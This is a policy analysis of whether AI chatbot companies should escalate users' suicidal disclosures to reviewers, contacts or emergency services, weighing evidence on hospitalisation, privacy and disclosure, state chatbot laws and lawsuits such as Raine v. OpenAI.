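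The best evidence on involuntary hospitalisation comes from *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there order hospitalisation more often than others, and patients see one doctor or another largely by chance. The study uses these differences between doctors to estimate the effects of hospitalisation. Simply comparing hospitalised patients with others would be misleading, because doctors hospitalise the people who seem most unwell.

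Suppose one doctor hospitalises 90 of every 100 patients and another hospitalises 70. If their patients are alike, about 20 of every 100 patients the first doctor sees are hospitalised only because they saw that doctor. We can then estimate how hospitalisation affected those 20 by comparing what later happens to the two doctors' patients.

For these patients, hospitalisation increased the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months. It also made them more likely to be charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that losing housing and earnings may be part of the reason.

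The result does not apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise, and hospital may well save some of their lives. It comes from one county and counts overdoses together with suicides. Everyone in the study had been evaluated, so the result does not cover people whom police visit and leave at home. Chatbot users may also be less unwell than the people evaluated, or may be harmed more by missing a few days of work.

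Even so, the study matters for chatbot companies because reviewers would be unsure about many of the cases they refer. If a visit leads to an evaluation, doctors could easily disagree about the user. A company cannot assume that a person is safer in hospital.

### The case for sending help

The clearest argument for dispatching emergency services is that an ambulance can save a person's life when an attempt is under way. This benefit comes from medical treatment, so it doesn't depend on whether a police visit makes the person feel better. Suicidal crises are also often short, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so someone who refuses help during a crisis may be grateful for it later.

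The company may also know more than anyone close to the user. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal, and her family did not know how bad things were. If a reviewer reads a clear statement that a user is about to die and does nothing, other people may never get the chance to act.

Altman defends the privacy of chats by comparing them to conversations with doctors and lawyers. But doctors can usually break confidentiality when a patient's life is in imminent danger, and Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI should have a similar exception. If users deserve the same protection as patients, the same exception seems justified, at least when the company has good evidence of imminent danger and can send help to the right place.

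### The case against

Opponents of dispatch can argue that a policy of sending police would save few lives and cause other deaths, without claiming that privacy matters more than life. Some flags are false, some addresses are wrong and some visits come too late. A frightening visit or an unnecessary stay in hospital can leave a person worse off. If users come to expect the police, some will stop telling the chatbot how they feel, and it will then be unable to offer them even gentler help.

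Fox News reports a rough estimate by Altman of how many ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. About 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and about 10% of the world uses ChatGPT, so he put the number of users among them at around 1,500. Even if all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, police visiting everyone in that group would see about 800 people for every one who would otherwise die that week.

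The real ratio would be less extreme because reviewers would select the most urgent cases, and because many more people attempt suicide than die from it. Altman's estimate also assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. But reviewers would have to select cases very accurately to make up for a starting point of one in 800, and there are no published figures on how accurately they can.

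### One borderline case

At 11.40 p.m., a 34-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has finished her goodbye letters and that tonight is the night. The chatbot asks whether she is safe and gives her a helpline number. She replies that she does not want to talk to anyone. A minute later she writes, "Forget it, I'm going to bed," and stops answering.

A reviewer opens the conversation at 12.20. The woman has not named a trusted contact. The company has her email address, a two-year-old billing address and an IP address in the same city. In an earlier chat, she wrote that police once handcuffed her during a crisis and that she would never ask for help again.

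Someone in favor of sending emergency services would point to the letters, the stated time and the silence. She may have said "I'm going to bed" only to end the conversation. If she has already hurt herself, the 40 minutes that have passed are a reason to hurry.

An opponent of contacting emergency services would point out that she may really be asleep. She might have moved house, in which case the police will wake a stranger. If she is at home, officers will repeat the experience that made her stop asking for help. She could be hospitalised against her will even though doctors would disagree about whether she needed it.

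The decision rule can show where the two sides differ. In the earlier illustration, an unneeded police visit did 2,000 units of harm. Someone who puts the benefit of a justified visit at 8,000 units would send police if the chance of an emergency was above 20%, while someone who puts it at 500 would do so only if the chance was above 80%. If both agree that the chance is 40%, the first would send police and the second would not.

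But the first person's estimate assumes that a visit usually saves a life. Here the address is doubtful, and help may arrive an hour or more after she stopped writing. If those problems cut the benefit from 8,000 to 2,000, the threshold rises to 50%, and the supporter should not send the police either. What happened to her before could also push the harm above 2,000 and raise the threshold further. A company with a reliable address and a crisis team that could arrive in ten minutes might reasonably decide otherwise.

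Doing nothing would also be a poor choice. The chatbot could send her a notification to ask directly whether she has done anything to hurt herself, with a single button for emergency help. If the company had her phone number, it could ask a crisis line to call her, since some lines already take calls from people worried about someone else. A counsellor might find out in a five-minute conversation what the reviewer cannot tell from the text. The company would have to arrange this with the crisis line in advance and pay for the extra staff.

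The answer would be different if she wrote that she had already hurt herself, felt faint and was at a particular address. An emergency would be very likely, and the company would know where to send help. She would need medical treatment that no chatbot or relative could give. The company should call an ambulance, tell her it is coming and keep the conversation going.

Taken literally, OpenAI's August 2025 policy would not allow the company to involve the police even then, though the policy does not mention ambulances. That seems too strict if police are the only way to get an ambulance crew to her. A narrow exception would cover the cases in which dispatch is most likely to help. It would require an attempt under way, not just stated intent, and a location the company has good reason to trust.

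Companies could also let adults enter a current address in advance, say whether they want emergency help sent if they stop responding, and ask for a mental health team where one exists. The woman in this example might have refused the police but agreed to a call from a counsellor, and the reviewer would have known that at 12.20.

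## Privacy and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts

The woman in the borderline case had decided never to ask for help again after police handcuffed her, yet she told a chatbot about her goodbye letters. If she found out that a stranger had read the chat, she might not tell the chatbot next time. A detector can only find what people write, so monitoring could hide some emergencies by discouraging people from mentioning them. The likelihood of this depends on what the company does with the chats and how people react when they know about it.

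### Five intrusions and what limits them

A company can intrude on a user's privacy in at least five ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

| Intrusion | What it costs the user | What can limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated scanning | Software scores every message, including those of people who are well | Deleting low scores at once, and a ban on using scores for advertising |
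| A stored risk label | A record of a possible crisis outlasts the crisis | Short retention, a right to see and correct the label, and a ban on using it for advertising or training |
| A reviewer reading the chat | A stranger learns what the user wrote | Hiding the user's name, and logging who opens each chat |
| An alert to someone the user knows | A friend or relative learns that something is wrong | Letting the user choose the person, and saying as little as possible |
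| Disclosure to the state | Police may act without the user's consent and keep a record | Narrow criteria, a second person's approval, and published counts |

A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so the company already has the text it scans. Scanning adds a judgement about the user's state of mind, which could interest an advertiser or an insurer. Banning other uses of that judgement removes much of the danger, as long as the ban covers the raw scores as well as the final flags.

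A stored label does more harm the longer it lasts. In the earlier example of a service with a million weekly users, the detector wrongly flagged 9,985 people a week. The company would hold about 40,000 false labels at any time if it deleted each one after four weeks, and about 519,000 if it kept them for a year, though many of those would be repeat labels on the same people.

A company that deletes crisis chats quickly loses the records it would need to investigate a missed emergency or a complaint. It could keep anonymous counts for longer and ask some users for permission to keep their cases. Banning training on these chats also deprives developers of real examples, which are already scarce. But training on a chat can expose it to more staff, and a model may later reproduce parts of it. Asking for consent once the crisis is over seems a reasonable compromise.

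Access logs record which employee opened which conversation, and when. They can deter a reviewer from looking up a former partner, but only if someone checks them. They do not reduce how much an authorised reviewer reads.

An alert to a contact or a referral to the police is different because the company cannot take it back. The contact will still know what was in the alert, and the police will still have their copy of the referral, even after the company deletes its own records. Safeguards for these two intrusions have to work before the company sends anything.

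### Why monitoring might keep people quiet

The argument that people will confide less if they expect a chatbot to alert the police also applies to alerting human reviewers or parents. Its premise is that people tell chatbots things because they expect nobody else to find out. The argument is strongest if the people who stop confiding are the ones in most danger.

Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often said they told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the chat felt private and free of judgement. For some users, that sense of privacy rests on a mistake. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States and found that participants wrongly believed the rules that protect talks with a licensed therapist also covered their chats. An honest privacy notice would correct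 the mistake but might make those people more guarded.

The claim that people say less about suicidal thoughts when they expect consequences is easier to test outside chatbots, because therapists, doctors and the military have faced this problem for decades.

### What people hide from clinicians

Hiding suicidal thoughts is common even in therapy. Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, cites an earlier survey of 547 therapy clients in which 31% said they had lied to their therapist about such thoughts.

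In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalised against their will. They expected this even if they admitted only mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled.

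All 66 clients had hidden their suicidal thoughts, so the study cannot show how many others had the same fear but disclosed their thoughts anyway. People may also find a practical reason easier to admit than shame. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy quotes a patient who denied having suicidal thoughts because talking about them would add "more shame and self-loathing", which a privacy policy would have done little to relieve.

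Younger patients give similar reasons. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered whether they had told the professional about the thoughts, 39% never had. The most common reason, which 133 people gave, was concern that the professional would not keep this confidential. That is about 70% of the people who had not disclosed, the group the question was for. The paper reports it as 25.9%, which is the share of the whole sample.

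Two thirds of the whole sample said a guarantee of confidentiality would make them more likely to disclose. But 54% said the same about being asked, and 61 people said one reason they hadn't disclosed was that nobody had asked. A monitored chatbot that asks directly about suicide might therefore get more disclosures than a private one that never asks.

These surveys record what people say about their own motives. *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) comes closer to measuring behaviour, by comparing the answers of 789 US National Guard personnel on two measures of current suicidal thoughts. Participants knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health staff, and that those staff would not see their answers to the other. On the private measure, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0%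 on the one linked to referral.

That is about 36% fewer reports when an answer could have consequences. The percentages imply that about 45 people reported suicidal thoughts only on the private measure and about 18 only on the other one, so some of the inconsistency must have nothing to do with confidentiality. The order of the two measures also did not vary, which could explain part of the gap. And soldiers may fear for their careers in a way that most ChatGPT users don't.

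### Teenagers and promises of confidentiality

The best experiment on promises of confidentiality is nearly 30 years old. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), researchers played 562 pupils at three Californian high schools a recording of a doctor's appointment. Each pupil heard one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with limits, or did not mention it.

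With either promise, 46.5% of pupils were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% without one. The wording made a clear difference to whether they would go back to the doctor:

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Willing to return |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 53% |
| A promise with limits | 62% |
| An unconditional promise | 72% |

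Admitting the limits of confidentiality lowered the figure by ten percentage points, but it was still higher than when confidentiality wasn't mentioned. With fewer than 200 pupils in each group, that second difference could be due to chance. The pupils also heard a recording and said what they would do, rather than deciding whether to tell their own doctor about an actual crisis.

*Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) studied a situation closer to a chatbot's warning. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the result: adolescents were 7% less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts in a research study when the consent form said that their parents or other professionals might be told. The summary does not make clear whether this was a relative drop of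 7% or a drop of seven percentage points. If eight in every 100 teenagers would normally disclose, a relative drop of 7% would leave more than seven who do, while a drop of seven percentage points would leave one.

Fox and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 US teenagers who had a history of self-injury or suicidal thoughts and had received mental health treatment. The most common barrier to honesty with a therapist was the worry that the therapist would tell their parents. Nearly half (48%) said a mental health professional had told a parent without their permission or had forced them to tell a parent themselves.

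How the parent found out seemed to affect how open teenagers were afterwards. Those who had only experienced forced disclosure to a parent were the most likely to later hide or lie about their suicidal thoughts, and the least likely to expect to tell a therapist in future. Teenagers whose therapists had only ever told a parent with their agreement, or helped them tell the parent themselves, often said the experience made them more open.

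Therapists may break confidences mainly in the most serious cases, and those teenagers might have become more secretive anyway. Only 64 teenagers were in the group whose disclosures were all forced. The researchers recruited through Instagram advertisements, and 95% of the participants who gave their sex were female at birth. Still, the pattern is a reason to prefer an alert that the teenager has agreed to over one sent without warning.

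There is also some evidence that people who value confidentiality most are in more danger. In a US study summarised by NEJM Clinician, boys who had avoided health care because of confidentiality concerns had higher rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts than boys who had not. The study does not establish whether the avoidance or the suicidal thoughts and attempts came first.

### What chatbot users say

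Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The more serious their problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis.

One explanation is that people with serious problems have seen escalation go wrong. Another is that some want to keep the freedom to act on their suicidal thoughts, which Blanchard also found among clients' reasons for concealment. Only the first would be a good reason for a company to hold back from escalating. The survey measured people's preferences, which may not predict what they would type to a chatbot. It also would have excluded anyone who had already stopped using chatbots because of monitoring.

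People may confide in chatbots mainly for reasons other than privacy. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, most of whom were already receiving clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI, given by 26%, was that they did not want to burden other people. For someone with this concern, an alert to a friend does what they were trying to avoid, even if it reveals very little.

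Users do not seem to complain about privacy often either. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two Reddit forums about AI harms by main theme, and privacy was the main theme of only 20 (1.69%). This is weak evidence, because one forum is about chatbot addiction and the other is mostly about wider dangers from AI. People who are holding something back are also unlikely to post about it.

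Some users respond to privacy concerns by changing services. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude almost exclusively for mental health because they trusted Anthropic's data protection more than OpenAI's. If many people did this, a company that introduced alerts might see fewer disclosures while the total across all services stayed the same. But some people could end up using a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

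People may also share more than they need to. *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and some could revise the transcript afterwards. Those who had an AI tool to help them edit disclosed fewer personal identifiers, with no loss of data quality. A chatbot could similarly suggest that users leave out surnames or workplaces, but those details would help someone find them in an emergency.

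None of these studies tested whether monitoring changes what people tell a chatbot about suicide. There seems to be no published experiment that does.

### Sophie Rottenberg

According to NPR, by the autumn of 2024 Sophie Rottenberg had moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, had helped her find a therapist. She still did not tell her parents or her therapist that she was suicidal.

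She told ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry using a popular prompt from Reddit. The prompt instructed the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, according to the television station WKBW. That may show how much she wanted privacy, or she may have copied the wording without thinking much about that part. ChatGPT still suggested professional help and the 988 helpline, but nobody knows whether she called.

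Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot took the place of conversations that might have saved her. She told NPR that without it there would probably have been "more spillover into her relationships with real people". On this view, the privacy of the chats added to the danger. An alert would have reached her parents, who were in the same house and wanted to help. One of them was an expert on depression.

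People who worry about monitoring can point to the same facts. Rottenberg chose not to tell her therapist about her suicidal thoughts, so she might not have told a chatbot that reported to her parents. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that nothing stops a person from using another account with no trusted contact. If Rottenberg hadn't told the chatbot either, she might have died with no record of those thoughts. A more private service could have kept her talking long enough to help her tell someone.

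Reiley thinks her daughter was deeply ashamed of struggling after a successful career. If shame was the main reason for her silence, a stronger promise of privacy might not have persuaded her to tell her therapist, and the prospect of an alert might have frightened her more than it would most people. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the chat log for NPR, said it called for exploring why Rottenberg did not want to tell a therapist or anyone else. ChatGPT could have asked her about that without any monitoring.

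One death cannot show what would have happened under a different policy.

### Samaritans Radar and Crisis Text Line

Two suicide prevention charities have already lost trust over how they handled data.

In October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that looked for signs of distress on Twitter. Anyone who signed up received an email when a person they followed posted a phrase such as "need someone to talk to". The people whose posts the app scanned had not agreed to this and did not know which of their followers had signed up.

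Samaritans pointed out that the posts its Radar app scanned were public. Critics replied that a bully or a violent former partner could also sign up for the app and learn when someone was at their weakest. People could opt out, but only if they knew about the app. The charity suspended Radar after nine days and closed it permanently the following year.

Trusted Contact avoids Radar's worst fault because the person at risk chooses who gets the alert. Alerts to parents are more like Radar's, although the teenager has to agree to link the accounts.

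In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers support by text message, had given Loris, a customer service software company it had helped create, data from its conversations. Crisis Text Line said it had removed identifying details and that people had agreed to its terms before they texted. Within days, after heavy criticism, it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had received.

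Many critics objected to the purpose the data was used for, so removing names did not resolve their objection. Someone who texts a crisis line has not meaningfully agreed to help a company improve its customer service, even if the terms of service include that consent. A chatbot company could face the same objection if it used risk flags to sell advertising or to make its product harder to stop using.

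Both cases show how fast a service can lose public support, but neither shows how many people then kept quiet about suicidal thoughts. That number would be hard to measure because people who decide not to text leave no record.

### Notice, consent and the cost of silence

Opponents and supporters of monitoring can both argue from the fact that nobody can help with an emergency they don't know about. Opponents conclude that a company should protect people's willingness to talk. Supporters reply that keeping people talking is of little use unless it leads to help, because when someone tells only a chatbot, nobody who could reach them knows.

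Suppose an ordinary private chat would help a share *s* of people in danger, and a share *d* of them would stop disclosing if the service were monitored. Monitoring then helps more people overall only if it helps more than *s* / (1 − *d*) of those who still disclose.

Suppose 1,000 people in danger would confide in a private chatbot, and its replies alone would help 50 of them. If monitoring deterred 36% of the 1,000, as the National Guard figures might suggest, 640 would still disclose, and the monitored service would have to help more than 7.8% of those to help more people than the private one. If monitoring deterred only 7%, the service would have to help more than 5.4%. Both rates look achievable if alerts work at all well. But if the private chatbot would help 500 of the 1,000, a monitored service that deterred 36% would have to help more than 78% of the rest.

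This assumes that the people who go quiet are in no more danger than those who keep talking, which the findings on boys and confidentiality give some reason to doubt. It also leaves out the harm to people the system flags by mistake. Nobody has published a value for *s* or *d* for a chatbot.

Telling users in advance what will happen if they disclose suicidal thoughts is partly a matter of honesty, which participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey ranked above warmth in a chatbot. It could make people more or less willing to disclose. Blanchard and Farber think that clients may have exaggerated ideas about what leads to hospitalisation, so a clear explanation might make them more open. A young adult in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a new counsellor because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her". Many chatbot users may be just as unsure, and a plain notice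 such as "we do not call the police about this" could reassure them, if it is true. An accurate notice will be less welcome to people like Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees, who believe they have more protection than they do, and it could make them disclose less.

The notice would need to explain what happens at each level, since "we may review your conversations for safety" could mean anything from showing a banner to sending police. Users should also see it before a crisis, so that they can choose whether to disclose. OpenAI's warning that it may notify a contact comes too late for users to make that choice.

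Opt-in alerts best fit the findings on teenagers, because disclosure they have agreed to seems to do less damage than forced disclosure. But Varadarajan and colleagues' results add to the doubt about whether the people in most danger would sign up. For adults, opt-in still seems the better default.

To measure how telling users about an alert system affects disclosure, a company could show new users one of several truthful descriptions of the same system, chosen at random, and compare how many in each group later mention suicidal thoughts. Such mentions are rare, so the groups would need to be very large. If 0.15% of users normally made an explicit disclosure and one description cut that by a tenth, the company would need roughly a million users in each group to detect the difference reliably. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that, and the company would only have to publish the totals.

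## What the law requires of chatbot operators

Since late 2025, several US states have required chatbot operators to look for users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. The two earliest laws, in California and New York, do not require operators to contact emergency services, and published summaries of the 2026 laws mention no such duty.

### The first two laws

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service or productivity are exempt, as are some video game characters and voice assistants. A product can fall under the law even if its maker doesn't market it as a companion, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to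 cover some general-purpose chatbots.

The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives operators four main duties concerning suicide and self-harm:

- Maintain a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service.
- Publish details of the protocol online.
- From 1 July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals the chatbot issued and what protocols the company uses.
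- Use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The law does not define suicidal ideation or set a minimum accuracy for detection. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were at risk, if the detector improved, or if it raised more false alarms. The California Department of Public Health (2025) still plans to use the reports to develop further policy recommendations.

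New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has been in force since November 2025. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), it covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. It also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot therefore has a stronger case for exemption in New York than in California.

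Article 47 is clearer about detection, however. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, then refer the user to a crisis service. The article defines self-harm to include injury without any intent to die, while SB 243 does not define the term. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, but Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that injured users have no right to sue under the article.

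### The laws passed in 2026

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. All of the laws require crisis referrals. Those in Georgia and Washington also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, and those in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people.

The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* notes that Oregon, Washington and New Hampshire allow private lawsuits. Oregon's law also covers signs of *intent* to self-harm, which an operator may have to infer from context.

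California passed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. Known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, it applies mainly to operators that let children use their chatbots, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. When an operator determines that a child's risk of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to 988 or a similar crisis line.

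Some news coverage describes a stronger duty. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents, but on Eichen and Leong's reading they can choose the crisis line instead. An earlier draft required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

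| Law | In force | Duty when a user is at risk | Publication or reporting | Who can sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Detect the risk and refer the user to a crisis service | None | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Protocol online, annual report from July 2027 | Anyone injured by a violation |
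| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Refer the user to crisis resources | Annual public report | Attorney general and private plaintiffs |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | If a child is in imminent danger, notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line | Child safety policy and audit summary | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |

According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, Adam's Law also requires an operator to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has alerted a parent, or if it knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats. In the second case, it must also tell a parent if practicable. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who sues over emotional harm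 must show "serious emotional distress", a term the law does not define, according to TCPAWorld's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (2026).

New York followed with a second law on 28 October, effective 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including encouragement of self-harm, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

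One rule in New York's proposed law could make risk harder to detect. According to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, it would bar chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session. Read literally, the rule could stop ChatGPT from using its safety summaries with teenagers in New York. Adam's Law similarly turns off persistent memory for children by default, with some exceptions from the age of 16. These rules may protect children from manipulation and excessive attachment, but lawmakers could do that and still allow memory used only for safety.

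Neither SB 243 nor Article 47 requires a person to review a flag. AB 1988, a 2026 California proposal, would have a human moderator decide what to do after a credible expression of crisis, according to another California Legislature analysis.

### Sharing a chat without the user's consent

The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits communication services from disclosing the contents of users' messages. Under an emergency exception, a provider may give messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury to someone, including the user, requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require the provider to disclose them.

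Congress passed the Act in 1986, and whether it applies to chatbot conversations is not settled. If it does, the emergency exception would not cover an alert to a friend, because a friend is not a government agency. Even an alert that says only that suicide came up would reveal something about the chat's contents. Trusted Contact avoids this problem because the user agrees to the alert in advance.

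In the borderline case of the woman who had written goodbye letters, the same rule would let the company tell the police what she wrote without asking her. It could probably give a private crisis line her phone number, but not the contents of her messages. The law may therefore make it easier to send the police than to arrange a call from a counsellor who knows what she wrote, though she might have preferred the call.

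Hanson points out that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut protect inferences about a person's mental health as health data, and a risk score is such an inference. One law may therefore require a company to detect self-harm risk while another restricts what it does with the result.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One such basis is protecting someone's vital interests, such as their life. But information about suicidal thoughts is health data, which has extra protection, and the vital-interests basis applies to it only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent.

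An unconscious user would clearly meet that condition. Someone who is awake and refuses help might not, although a severe crisis can affect a person's capacity to decide. The ground suits scanning everyone's chats even less, since most users are well and able to consent. A company would probably need explicit consent or a specific national law to do that. UK data protection law, for example, has a condition for safeguarding children and adults at risk, which can apply without consent.

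The UK's Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, but *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its narrow definitions. The Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, and a private chat with an AI may be neither. If the Act were extended to these assistants, their operators would have to reduce content that promotes suicide, but they might not have to detect when a user is in danger.

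### A therapist's duty to protect

Some people argue that a chatbot operator should have a duty like a therapist's. The best-known version of the therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go, and he killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

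The court held that if a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or taking another step, depending on the case.

*Tarasoff* was about violence towards others. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend it to require therapists to warn a suicidal patient's parents. A therapist can still be liable for treating a suicidal patient carelessly, but that liability comes from the professional relationship.

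*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a case about pastors, may be a closer match for chatbots. The parents of a young man who had died by suicide argued that the pastors who counselled him should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court found that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty. One of its concerns was that people might stop seeking help if they feared their disclosures could lead to involuntary commitment.

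The case for extending a duty to chatbot operators is that an operator may know about a danger that nobody else does, as Sophie Rottenberg's death shows. The operator also profits from a product people confide in, and it can afford to test a detector and hire reviewers, which most churches cannot. It might meet a duty of reasonable care without calling the police, by asking the user a direct question or offering to connect them with a counsellor.

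Opponents can reply that a therapist has examined the patient and usually knows their name, while an operator may have only some text and an email address. Even therapists predict suicide poorly, and a company would have to apply the duty to millions of conversations. The court in *Nally* was also concerned about fear of disclosure, and that concern applies to chatbots too.

Some evidence suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. Edwards (2014) compared US states and estimated that homicides rose after states made the duty mandatory, possibly because patients told therapists less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The study concerned violence towards others, and states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways, so its findings are only a reason for caution in suicide policy.

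A duty to take reasonable care seems more defensible than a duty to alert someone. Under the first, a court could examine whether the company had tested its detector and responded to repeated flags, without assuming that every high risk score required a police visit.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

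Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with high confidence, and that the flags became more frequent in the months before he died. According to the complaint, OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. The parents later added a claim that the company had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm conversations.

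OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer, filed in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people, that his suicidal thoughts began before he used the product, and that he had broken its terms of use. Those terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm.

The flags bear on what OpenAI knew or should have known. A rising number of flags on one account over months is much stronger evidence that Adam was in danger than a single high moderation score would be. But if no employee saw the flags, the court may have to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has recorded.

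The case does not appear to have reached a verdict. Lecher writes that Adam died after receiving "tips" from ChatGPT, but in September 2026 the Los Angeles Times still described the claim about methods as an allegation. OpenAI supported Adam's Law that month while still facing the lawsuit.

Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, carried by Boston 25 News.

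### The Character.AI cases

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship and failed to respond properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

Character.AI argued the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. Google said it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app.

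Peart and colleagues report that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits that several families had brought over teenagers' suicides. The settlements leave the main legal questions unanswered, because no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused a death.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. By October 2025, no court had decided whether it also covers text that an AI company's own model generates, according to Peart and colleagues. A broad ruling in the companies' favour would remove much of the pressure these lawsuits create.

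### What liability encourages companies to do

Liability can push a company to show too many warning banners, because a missed emergency may lead to a lawsuit and an unneeded banner rarely will. Suppose each unneeded banner costs a company ten cents in lost use, and each missed referral costs it $1,000 under SB 243. Under the decision rule from the discussion of thresholds, the company would save money by showing the banner to anyone with more than about a 0.01% chance of being at risk. But if only one missed referral in 100 led to an award, the threshold would rise to about 1%. That is higher than the 0.5% in the earlier illustration, so the law could also lead to too few banners. The possibility of a wrongful death claim would lower the threshold again.

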